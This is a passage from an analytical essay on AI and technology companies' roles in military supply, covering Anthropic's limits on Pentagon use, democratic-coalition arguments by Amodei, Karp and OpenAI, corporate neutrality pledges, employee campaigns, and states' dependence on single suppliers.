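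### A refusal or only a warning

Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, but less about what would happen if the military went without Claude. Whether one wrong target in a hundred is tolerable depends on the alternative, which might be a careful human operator or a missile that nobody can intercept in time. Technical knowledge alone therefore supports a warning, but a refusal needs a further premise, such as that a maker shares the blame for deaths it could foresee.

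Amodei gives a reason for refusing when he writes that Anthropic won't knowingly provide a product that puts "America's warfighters and civilians at risk". Commanders routinely accept risks on behalf of their soldiers, but it is much less clear that they can accept a faulty product on behalf of civilians. An engineer may likewise refuse to certify a bridge that its owner is willing to open, and people don't regard that refusal as taking over transport policy.

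Engineers, however, work to published standards. The Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists point to the self-driving car company Waymo, which holds itself to a standard of "demonstrably safe AI". With agreed tests for weapons, Anthropic's refusal would be easier to check, and the Pentagon would know when to expect it to end. Without them, Anthropic is asking the Pentagon to trust its judgement about its own product.

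Two of the appeals judges used the reliability argument against Anthropic. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," Gregory Katsas said at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. If unpredictability were enough to exclude a supplier, the Pentagon would have to exclude every supplier of these models, so unpredictability is a better reason for not letting any of them fire weapons on their own.

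The reliability argument may also rule out more military uses than Anthropic wants. The Tech Justice Law Project, describing the same human rights brief, argues that AI systems draw on so much data that people can't meaningfully review the attacks they recommend. On this account, the armed forces that struck Iran were in effect deferring to the machine, even though a person was formally in charge. Anthropic could reply that a person who can reject a recommendation will catch some errors and can be held responsible for the rest. This is plausible when the person has an hour to check a target, but much less so when they have a few seconds.

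### Refusals that Anthropic's supporters would dislike

A general right to refuse would also protect companies whose reasons Anthropic's supporters find appalling. A pacifist owner might deny Ukraine the partially autonomous weapons that Amodei calls vital. A company with large sales in China might object on moral grounds to helping defend Taiwan. The argument from freedom of contract covers both refusals. The argument from moral complicity covers the pacifist's refusal, and also the other company's if its objection is sincere, which outsiders can hardly check. Neither company could appeal to product safety without evidence of a fault.

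Some supporters avoid the problem by endorsing only the content of Anthropic's refusal. The theologians say they support its "particular stand" on two matters but do not favor the company in general. This position is consistent, but it does not provide a rule that people with different values could share.

Those who want such a rule can ask for fair procedure instead. A company would have to state its limits before the sale, keep them unchanged during an operation and give the customer time to find another supplier. Anthropic does fairly well by this standard. Its terms for the Pentagon had included its two limits throughout, and it offered to keep Claude available during a transition. SpaceX's refusal to extend Starlink to Sevastopol is harder to judge, because much depends on whether Ukraine already knew the limits of the coverage when it planned the attack.

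A fair procedure for refusing doesn't help a customer much if it has no other supplier. If every capable lab refused the same use, together they would impose a ban that no legislature had passed, and it could cover missile defence as easily as surveillance. The Pentagon has eight other suppliers, which makes Anthropic's refusal easier to tolerate but also means that the refusal alone does little to protect Americans.

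## The view that companies should arm democracies and deny their rivals

Some executives think a technology company should deliberately choose a side by supplying democracies with its best technology and keeping that technology from governments that threaten those democracies. Dario Amodei, who made the two refusals to the Pentagon, holds this view too. He wants to limit what democracies do with AI, but he also wants them to have better AI than anyone else.

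### Amodei's coalition

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI, even if only for a while. It would secure its own supply chain, build more powerful systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority (the stick) and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy (the carrot). Amodei hoped that even the worst adversaries would eventually prefer the benefits to competing with a stronger foe. In *The Hopium Wars*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark (2024) attacks the plan after quoting it at length, including Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed.

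Amodei gave fuller reasons in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Autocrats currently need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse orders they find too cruel. AI would remove that limit. It could also decide wars, because a country without powerful AI could not defend itself against the drones and cyberattacks of a country that had it. And each generation of AI can help build the next, so a small lead might grow until nobody could close it. Amodei fears China's Communist Party most, because China combines skill in AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state.

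The case for hurrying depends mostly on the claim that a lead grows. If it doesn't, the coalition gains a few years before its rivals catch up. Amodei replies that even a balance of power would leave people in autocracies under a government they could not overthrow. But a democratic lead might not free them either. North (2025), in *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay*, objects that autocrats can do great harm with primitive AI and are already good at controlling what their citizens read.

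By June 2026 the plan had become more specific. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that members of the coalition share chips and chip-making equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would defend one another with AI-led cyberdefences, drones and shared intelligence, while each kept full authority over its own affairs. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression at home. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and later admit other countries willing to meet its standards.

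Most of this is work for governments, since a company can't sign a defence pact or ban another firm's exports. A lab can only supply the coalition's armed forces and refuse to supply the coalition's rivals. In 2024 Amodei called it "dangerous to view companies as unilaterally shaping the world", and a lab that follows its government's lead is consistent with that warning. But if it goes further than the law requires, it is choosing for itself which countries to favour, and Palmer Luckey thinks no defence company should do that.

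### Karp's debt

Alex Karp reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In April 2026 his company, Palantir, published *The Technological Republic, in brief*, 22 points from a book he wrote with Nicholas Zamiska, its head of corporate affairs. They argue that Silicon Valley owes a "moral debt" to the country that made its rise possible, and that its engineers must therefore help to defend it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'* that the debt arose because the government helped to pay for the research behind rockets, satellites and medicines. Karp and Zamiska add that somebody will build AI weapons in any case, so what matters is who builds them and why. They say that if a US Marine asks for a better rifle, the country should build it, and that it should do the same for software.

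Even if the debt is real, it's unclear why a company has to repay it in weapons. Taxes or work on public health would also repay the public. The debt Karp describes is owed to a country, whereas Amodei's loyalty is to a form of government. If the United States became an autocracy, Amodei's reason for arming it would disappear, but Karp's would not, at least as he states it. By Karp's reasoning, an engineer in Shenzhen whose company grew out of state-funded research could owe Beijing the same service.

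Karp would presumably answer with two of his other points, that no country has done more to advance progressive values and that American power has made a long peace possible. But this makes the argument depend on America's good record, so a supplier who accepts it has to keep checking the record and can't promise to build whatever the Marine asks for.

The claim that somebody will build AI weapons anyway is also weaker than it looks, because it gives a company a reason to take part only if its contribution would make a difference. The Pentagon already has plenty of other AI suppliers. Palantir, which took on Project Maven after Google left, has a commercial interest in the argument. Still, Karp asks something of citizens as well as companies, and wants the country to consider replacing its all-volunteer force with universal service so that everyone shares the risk of the next war.

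### OpenAI's "democratic AI"

OpenAI built an export programme, OpenAI for Countries, around a similar idea. At the launch, OpenAI (2025) defined "democratic AI" as AI that protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles, such as people's freedom to choose how they use AI, a bar on governments using AI to amass control, and a free market. OpenAI executive Chris Lehane said the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025). A month later, OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) identified autocratic AI with China.

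None of OpenAI's three examples requires the customer's government to hold elections. In practice, "democratic AI" often means American AI. OpenAI said that working closely with the US government was the best way to advance democratic AI, and its security plan for the programme aimed at a broad coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI". Partner countries would get data centres, a customised ChatGPT and a fund for start-ups, and in return would help pay to expand Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell Democratic AI* describes the data centres as a way to lock in relationships with other countries. OpenAI could want both to help democracies and to have customers who find it hard to leave, but a government should consider the second motive before it signs.

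### Ukraine as the precedent

Supporters of this view can point to what technology companies did for Ukraine. Amazon rescued the state's records. It and Microsoft also moved the software of Ukrainian public bodies and businesses from local servers to the cloud, and helped detect and respond to cyberattacks. Google created an air raid alert app and expanded Project Shield, its free protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic. The satellite companies Maxar Technologies and Capella Space released images that helped expose Russian war crimes. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up a centre to curb disinformation from Russian state media. *Ukraine one year on*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, concludes that the companies went to war "voluntarily and largely at their own cost".

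The companies also gained from helping. The think tank's analysts believe the war established them as independent actors in international politics. In Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *After Two Years of the Russo-Ukraine War* (2024), Daniel Rakov, an Israeli reserve intelligence officer, doubts that solidarity fully explains SpaceX's help, because Western governments paid a significant part of the bill and the income helped raise the company's valuation. Mixed motives don't make the help less useful, but they do suggest that a country shouldn't count on it continuing when the publicity fades or the costs rise.

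Ukraine was also an easy case because the companies' home governments wanted it to survive, so companies could help without going against them. The episode shows that companies can act within days. It gives little evidence of how well they would choose if the United States and its allies disagreed about a war, or if the country asking for help were fighting one of a company's large customers.

The companies also may not have been following the rule that Amodei proposes. Ukraine's most obvious claim to help was that Russia had invaded it. Kuwait had a similar claim when Iraq invaded it in 1990, though Kuwait was not a democracy. A company that aimed to help victims of aggression would supply some autocracies and would sometimes have to refuse a democracy. It would have had to decide, for instance, whether the United States was the aggressor in its war on Iran. A company that arms democracies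 can avoid that judgement, so its rule is easier to apply, but it may end up arming the aggressor.

### Choosing customers by owner

AI labs put the view into practice mainly by deciding who may open an account. Anthropic had long barred customers in China and some other places, but Chinese companies kept getting access through subsidiaries abroad. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore were used to get round controls on American technology. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the ban to any organisation that an unsupported jurisdiction controls through ownership, wherever it operates, including those more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. An observer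 quoted in Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) called it the first formal, public ban of this kind by a major American AI company.

The two main reasons Anthropic gave were that a subsidiary could use Claude to build applications that end up serving a hostile army or intelligence service, and that it could use Claude's outputs to train a competing model. The company presented the change as part of its commitment to advancing "democratic interests". It gave up paying customers to make the change, which is some evidence that the commitment was sincere.

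The rule is easy to state but only loosely related to the danger. A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore loses access even if it only writes hospital software. A firm that is 40% owned by Chinese companies may remain a customer unless they control it in some other way. Individuals can evade the location ban. RTÉ reported in 2025 that some people in China reached Claude and ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI doesn't offer its products in China either, and according to the same report, their absence spurred the growth of Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu.

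Amodei therefore considers it more important to restrict chips, which a rival can't get by opening an account under another name. He calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI and wants democracies to sell China neither. Opponents reply that spreading American technology around the world helps America win. Amodei compares this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. The comparison works only if AI matters as much as he expects. If AI turns out to be more like telecommunications, his opponents have a reasonable case for keeping foreign buyers dependent on American suppliers. Either way, governments decide on chip exports, and since 2026 the US government has also intervened in who may use the strongest models.

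### The same reasoning applied to American companies

Anthropic justifies excluding Chinese-owned firms on the grounds that legal requirements can compel companies under Chinese control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It says these companies find the pressure hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. On this reasoning, a Chinese company's good intentions offer its customers little protection. A Chinese company can also affect a war without meaning to, as DJI did in Ukraine.

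People outside the United States can reason about American companies in much the same way. Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and Karp thinks American engineers have a duty to help their country's armed forces even if they aren't forced to. According to research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), Chinese military researchers already saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power. The Pentagon's agreements with Google and seven other companies have since given them more reason to think so.

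The best reply is that American companies can challenge their government in court, as Anthropic did. It is hard to imagine a Chinese lab suing the People's Liberation Army and staying in business. This difference matters, but it mainly protects the company. A hospital in Jakarta that relies on an American model has no standing in the dispute, and would still lose its service if Washington ordered a cutoff and the courts upheld it.

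### Who counts as a democracy

OpenAI has said the most publicly about how it will choose between governments. In its national security principles of July 2026, the company says it expects to work with the United States and its allies, but concedes that some important allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". Strategic alignment can count in such a country's favour, but OpenAI will also consider how the country is governed, whether it respects human rights, who oversees its agencies and how risky the proposed use is.

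The partners OpenAI has named so far are easy cases. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and EU institutions as recipients of special access for cyberdefence, and describes a growing partnership with Britain. The principles will matter more when an undemocratic ally with a large budget applies. OpenAI expects its decisions to form a body of precedent, like case law, but it has promised to share this precedent with its staff, not with the public. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether it treats similar governments alike.

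Amodei would judge countries by what they do with AI. His proposed safeguards include banning fully autonomous weapons at home and stopping agencies from buying bulk data about their own citizens. The United States doesn't yet meet this standard, since its agencies buy such data. A coalition without the United States would have little AI to share, so the founding members would have to join by promising to reform. That may be reasonable, but the coalition would have trouble explaining why a less democratic country couldn't do the same.

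If a company misjudges who should have its technology, the mistake is harder to correct when it has exported hardware, because a lab can close an account quickly but can't easily take back a building full of chips. Amodei worries about large data centres in undemocratic countries, including some that companies from democracies are building, because the host governments could seize the machines and run powerful AI on them.

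### When a favoured government changes

A democracy that deserves support when it signs a contract may not deserve it five years later. Amodei accepts this. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which sometimes attacks it, and he notes that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. He worries especially that AI would let a handful of people run a drone army without needing anyone else to obey them.

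Amodei's critics think the problem already exists. A writer in Current Affairs accuses him of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while handing AI to a US government that had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another into submission. Amodei's caveats about abuse mostly concern what a government does to its own people, and offer less protection to foreigners attacked by a democracy's army. His rule of using AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries" leaves it unclear whether a democracy could use AI to invade a neighbour.

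Patell and Guest describe a related difficulty in theories of how states reassure each other. These theories usually assume that a state's aims stay fixed, but officials leave office and the ones who remain change their minds, perhaps especially once they have overwhelming power. A supplier faces the same uncertainty about its customer, whose aims can also change quickly. Less than a year after the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, for example, it and Anthropic were in open conflict over the model's limits, and Anthropic could not take back the models it had already delivered.

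OpenAI offers two partial remedies. It says it may narrow, suspend or end a partnership if a government persistently departs from its principles. This threat has some force because OpenAI delivers its models through the cloud. In August 2026 it also launched a programme to give oversight bodies the expertise and tools to scrutinise how governments use AI for national security (OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026). Amodei prefers legal limits, such as giving judges or a review panel an off switch for autonomous weapons. His remedy would be stronger because it wouldn't depend on a company being willing to act, but a legislature has to enact it before the government turns bad. OpenAI can act without waiting for Congress, but then a private company is judging whether an elected government is still democratic enough.

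### Whether seeking a lead starts the race

Tegmark argues that the coalition would start the race it hopes to win. If the West races to build AI that matches people at nearly every mental task, he says, China will race too, and both will neglect safety to get there first. He calls this a "suicide race" because he thinks both sides lose if either builds such a system before anyone knows how to control it. He wants each country, out of self-interest, to set safety standards, permit AI tools that meet them and hold back any system whose makers can't show that it can be controlled. The United States and China could later align their standards and press other countries to adopt them.

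In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author also reject the race on grounds of self-interest, arguing that its supporters underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives.

Amodei can reply that a coalition can lead by slowing its rival as well as by moving faster itself. A ban on chip sales doesn't require anyone to skip a safety test, and a longer lead would give careful developers more time. His recent proposals fit this reply better than his original one. In 2024 he wanted the coalition to scale quickly, but by June 2026 he was asking for mandatory outside testing of frontier models and government power to block dangerous ones. But the reply only works if the leaders spend the extra time on safety, and American labs also race against each other.

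A reader commenting on Tegmark's essay suggested that the two camps in this debate disagree mainly about whether losing control of AI or permanent authoritarian rule is the worse or more likely disaster. Someone who thinks control is nearly hopeless should want neither democracies nor their rivals to build advanced AI, but there is much more reason to want democracies ahead if you expect labs to solve the control problem and fear what Beijing would do with the result.

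Even a safe lead in AI could provoke a war. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will necessarily give any country lasting dominance, but they point out that fear of such dominance could be enough to make a rival attack. A government that expected the United States to use AI to destroy it might attack first, and might accept some risk of nuclear war to do so. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Patell and Guest want Washington to commit credibly to not threatening other countries' survival, and they think modest reassurance could be enough while rivals remain unsure what AI can do.

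Amodei's plan offers rivals a share in AI's benefits, but little reassurance. He wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he considers whether autocracy might become unacceptable as a form of government once powerful AI exists. He may be right that nobody should have to live under an AI-enabled dictatorship. But China's leaders could reasonably conclude that the coalition's success would end their rule, which gives them a strong reason to race, and perhaps to do something worse if they are losing.

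## The view that companies should stay neutral or stay out

A company that arms democracies has to judge which governments deserve its help. Some executives and employees think companies should avoid that judgement by not taking sides, and they have proposed two ways to do so. Under *neutrality*, a company protects all its customers, including governments that are fighting each other, and helps none of them attack. Under *abstention*, it supplies nothing to any armed force. A neutral company might protect the email of two opposing armies from hackers, while an abstaining company would not sell email services to either army.

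### A "Digital Switzerland"

The best-known case for neutrality comes from Brad Smith, in Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017). He argued that states now attack civilians online in peacetime, and that the cables, data centres and phones they attack are mostly private property, so technology companies are usually the first to respond. He wanted governments to sign a treaty promising not to target private companies or critical infrastructure, and to report software flaws to the makers instead of stockpiling them. An independent body, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would publish evidence of which state was behind an attack.

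Companies would act as a "neutral Digital Switzerland". They would protect customers everywhere, refuse to help attack any of them, and give every user the same security fixes. Smith called this "100 percent defense and zero percent offense". He thought every government, whatever its politics, needs computer systems it can trust, and a government has little reason to trust a supplier that helps its enemies attack it. But his promise covered only cybersecurity, so a company could keep it while selling cloud storage to an army that was bombing a neighbouring country.

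Governments never adopted the treaty, but in April 2018, 34 companies, including Microsoft, Facebook, Cisco, Nokia and Oracle, signed their own pledge, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, according to the group's launch statement, *Signing pledge to fight cyberattacks, 34 leading companies promise equal protection* (2018). Apple, Google and Amazon did not join at launch, as PC Gamer's *Dozens of tech firms sign pact promising to protect citizens from cyberattacks* noted. The Swiss think tank foraus pointed out that no Russian or Chinese firms had joined either, and that because the pledge is voluntary, nobody can hold the signatories to it as they could a government.

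The signatories also promised less than Smith had. In the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, they pledge not to help governments launch cyberattacks against "innocent citizens and enterprises". They could still help a government attack an enemy's military network without breaking that pledge.

In *Digital Switzerlands*, legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr (2019) argues that comparing technology companies to Switzerland implies both that they are on a par with states and that they are neutral between them. The first claim is only partly true. Some companies have as many users as China has people, but they have no territory and must obey the law wherever they operate. If a government makes a demand they dislike, they may have to comply or leave the country, a choice Switzerland doesn't face.

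She thinks the claim to neutrality serves the companies' commercial interests. In 2017 Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned only 47% of its revenue in the United States, and Apple about 37% of its sales. Such companies have good reason to refuse the US government any favour they would refuse other governments. Microsoft's Scott Charney said that when one country attacks another, "that's one customer attacking another customer".

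The international law of neutrality binds states and applies only during international armed conflicts, but Eichensehr sees similarities between it and what the companies promise. Under a 1907 Hague Convention, a neutral state may let warring states use its telegraph and telephone cables, but if it restricts one side, it must restrict the other equally. By this standard, DJI was neutral when it suspended business in both Russia and Ukraine, while a company that serves only one of them is not neutral, even if it has good reasons.

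Eichensehr also predicts that companies that take the idea seriously will resist a government when they can credibly claim to protect users against it, and comply when the government and users seem to be on the same side, as with a democratically enacted law. She acknowledges that this is harder to apply when users' interests conflict. War is an extreme case, because what protects a company's users in Ukraine may endanger its users in Russia.

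### What the signatories did after February 2022

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord did not try to sound impartial about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which it called "tragic and inexcusable" in *The Technology Industry and the Age of Hybrid Warfare*. It still presented the companies' response as consistent with their principles. It said their highest priority was to protect customers from cyberattacks and that they would follow government sanctions. The companies also called on both sides to obey international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict.

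Defending Ukraine's networks, as Microsoft and others did, can be consistent with neutrality. Smith had promised to defend any customer under attack, and Ukraine was attacked far more than most. According to the same statement, nearly one in five of the state cyberattacks Microsoft observed in the year before the invasion targeted Ukraine. A rule can treat two countries alike even if one needs much more help. But a neutral company would also have to help a Russian customer attacked by Ukrainian hackers.

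The withdrawal from Russia is much harder to reconcile with a promise to protect customers everywhere. Microsoft suspended sales there, and Oracle suspended all its operations after an appeal from Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, according to ITPro's *Microsoft suspends sales in Russia amid mass tech boycott*. Sanctions can explain only the steps they required. If a company stays neutral only as far as its home government's sanctions permit, that government partly decides which side the company takes.

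Switzerland itself made a similar compromise, adopting the European Union's sanctions but refusing to supply weapons. Its president, Ignazio Cassis, said in a speech quoted by SwissCommunity, "Playing into the hands of an aggressor is not being neutral." If the companies adopted his definition, they would have to decide who the aggressor is, which is the kind of judgement that staying neutral was supposed to avoid.

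The rule against offence has loosened too. Smith wanted companies to pledge not to help with offensive actions anywhere. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord later reaffirmed its "no offense" principle in a statement on offensive cyber postures, but accepted that companies may give governments limited technical help to disrupt attackers if the law clearly authorises it. Microsoft and Oracle have since accepted the Pentagon's lawful-use standard, which does not rule out offence.

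### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

Support for staying out has come mainly from employees. In April 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Google's work on drone footage for Project Maven and to adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned.

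In June, under pressure from its employees, Google said it would not renew the Maven contract. It also published principles ruling out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, but said it would continue other work with armed forces.

Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and a fellow executive justified this by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that like-minded companies and governments should work together on national security. Google had also made it harder for employees to organise. After Maven, it restricted internal communication and shut down many mailing lists and its internal social network, a source told Fortune (2026).

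### Campaigns over Israel

No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign by Google and Amazon workers, opposes Project Nimbus, the two companies' $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel. The campaign began in 2021 with a letter that more than 90 Google employees and 300 Amazon employees signed internally. They wanted their employers to leave the project and cut ties with the Israeli military. Google kept the contract and, by the campaign's count, fired about 50 people after sit-ins at its offices in April 2024.

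No Azure for Apartheid, named after Microsoft's cloud service, has seen more change. Workers, former employees and local activists set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters in August 2025, and a month later the company disabled services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. *After the Storm over the IDF and 8200* (Edelson, 2026), published by the Israeli news site ynet, reports that in June 2026 Microsoft announced stricter human rights checks on security customers and new channels for employees to report concerns. The company also removed many senior executives of its Israeli operations, according to IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026).

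It's hard to say how much of this the campaign achieved. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) writes that press reports had stung Microsoft, and that the company had discovered a risk of prosecution in Europe because of its Israeli subsidiary's activities. Employees probably made the issue harder to ignore, but the risk of prosecution would have given the company reason to act without them. The organisers protested at Microsoft's annual developer conference for a third year in June, according to The Arab Daily News' *NO AZURE FOR APARTHEID* (2026). In August they were still demanding that the company cut all ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

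These two campaigns object to companies supplying a particular customer, so a company could meet their demands and still supply other armies. Their argument is closer to the one about moral complicity than to the case for staying out altogether.

### The 2026 letter and the union

In April 2026, Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified AI work for the Pentagon. More than 580 signed at first, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. In May, a DeepMind researcher told Fortune that the total had reached around a thousand. The signatories mainly argued that on an isolated network, Google would have to trust the Pentagon not to use Google's AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. They also wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according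 to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

Google signed the agreement anyway. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, posted that he felt "incredibly ashamed" (IBTimes UK, *'Incredibly Ashamed'*). The letter had about a third as many signatories as the first Maven letter, although Google's workforce had more than doubled since then. Its demand was also narrower, because Google could have accepted it and continued unclassified military work.

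Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). She had come to see her work on the grids as "building the nice face of the devil" (Breese, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, 2026). The BBC spoke to several other DeepMind workers who had resigned or were leaving (Slashdot, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*, 2026).

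Liguori also published her employment contract, which barred staff from criticising DeepMind for life. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company is now looking to amend that clause. This would be a real concession on what former staff can say, but it wouldn't affect the military contracts.

Other DeepMind employees in London want a union. On 12 November, two unions asked a British government body, the Central Arbitration Committee, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The union would represent 1,000 to 1,200 people. Its supporters want staff to be able to refuse, on ethical grounds, projects such as technology that would let armies automate killing. Steinhorn reports management's reply that a union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay.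 Even if the employees won the right to refuse, Google could keep its military contracts and assign the work to people who didn't object.

### Who gains when a company stays out

Treating both sides of a war equally can hurt one side much more than the other. In 1991 the UN Security Council banned arms sales to the whole of Yugoslavia. The ban hurt Bosnia's new government much more than the Bosnian Serb forces, who had inherited weapons from the Yugoslav army. If every technology company had refused to supply either side in the war in Ukraine, Ukraine would probably have suffered more than Russia, because its army was smaller and its networks were more damaged.

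Supporters of neutrality have a good argument in cyberdefence, because a promise to defend everyone most helps the side that is attacked most. Supporters of abstention can't make that argument. They can point out that the customers they object to, the American and Israeli armed forces, are usually the stronger side. That is a reason to refuse those customers, but a rule against supplying any military would also have denied help to Ukraine.

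Many people also reject neutrality between an aggressor and its victim on principle. When Switzerland refused to let other countries send Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine, the Ukrainian foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, said that "pretending to be 'neutral' equals taking Russia's side", according to Swissinfo. Eichensehr cites a commission set up by the Swiss government, which found that ordinary dealings with German banks during the Second World War had helped Germany pay for its war economy, without necessarily breaking the law.

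Smith would reply that protecting civilians sometimes requires the trust of both sides. He compared technology companies to the Red Cross, which can visit prisoners partly because it doesn't join the fighting. The comparison is reasonable for a company that repairs hospital networks, but much less convincing for one that also sells AI to one of the armies.

### If someone else will do the work

If a company refuses military work, a less careful one may take its place. Palantir took over Google's work on Maven. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Google accepted a contract with weaker limits than Anthropic had wanted. A company that stays can at least negotiate limits, as OpenAI did on surveillance.

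The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed this problem in 1973, using the example of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical warfare. George is offered a job researching it, and learns that if he declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. If only consequences matter, George should probably accept. Williams thought this reasoning leaves out each person's special responsibility for their own actions.

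Google's employees reason in much the same way. The Maven letter's signatories wrote that the company could not hand its moral responsibility to others, and that participating was no safer for Google because its rivals were doing it too. In 2026, employees argued that their "proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its worst uses, according to Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work*. The Maven letter's argument justifies refusing even if the refusal changes nothing, while the 2026 argument depends more on results, because someone who wants to prevent a harmful use has to ask whether leaving makes it less likely.

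Replacements are also not always easy to find. The DeepMind employees who spoke to Steinhorn think their skills are scarce enough to give them leverage, and Liguori suggested that AI companies could not withstand a strike by the people who maintain their models. If staff at several labs refused the same work together, the Pentagon might struggle to replace them. The staff would then be deciding what an elected government's armed forces could have, a power that Emil Michael objects to companies having.

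## The view that no single company should be able to decide

People who hold the fifth view think the main problem is dependence on a single company. An army that relies on one AI model loses access to it if the lab's chief executive refuses to supply it or the staff go on strike. A company with excellent judgement today may have a new owner in five years, and its customers will have no say in that either. Supporters of this view therefore spend little time on which choices a company should make, and want customers to be able to keep operating regardless of what it decides.

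Bienvenue and colleagues base their case on Ukraine, whose forces had no software or hardware of their own for essential intelligence tasks when Russia invaded, and accepted them from companies. They conclude that authority is moving from states to companies, because a technology company now keeps control of systems that shape its customer's decisions, while its market value depends on looking successful in the war. The profit motive is not new, since arms makers have had shareholders for decades. The paper documents Ukraine's dependence better than its effects, and gives no example of one of these companies overruling a Ukrainian commander. Ukraine's reliance on Starlink is a better example of the shift in authority.

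Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, try to say what exactly a state loses. They define *decision sovereignty* as a state's control over six things:

- which AI outputs may inform which actions
- how the system divides tasks among models
- when a model changes
- what the system refuses to do
- the records of what it did
- who gives final approval

Keeping a human in charge of the last step isn't enough for decision sovereignty. An officer can approve every strike and still lack it if a supplier's policies determine which options appear on the screen.

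Wei and Shu think a supplier can gain this influence without meaning any harm. It can build restrictions into a model, update the model, threaten to withdraw it, or leave the customer unable to find out why the model refused a request. A military may also gradually adapt its habits to what the product does well, which is hard to prevent by contract.

### Who cut off the satellite images

Commercial satellite imagery is the clearest example of dependence. Armies use it to find targets, and journalists use it to check armies' claims. According to The National (2026), the United States has in practice held a near-monopoly over much of the most detailed imagery on sale.

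In March 2025 the US government cut off Ukraine's access to an important source of these images. Because President Trump had paused intelligence and military aid, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency suspended Ukraine's accounts on its portal for commercial images that the government had bought. Some online reports blamed the American company Maxar, which hosted the portal, but Maxar (2025) said that Ukraine was not one of its direct customers and that any disruption resulted from another customer's decision. Ukraine could still buy images directly from the companies, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025). Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025) reported that users began to regain access on 12 March, a day after talks between the two governments ended the restrictions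 on military aid.

The portal carried images sold by many companies, but having several suppliers did not protect Ukraine, because it relied on one government to pass the images on.

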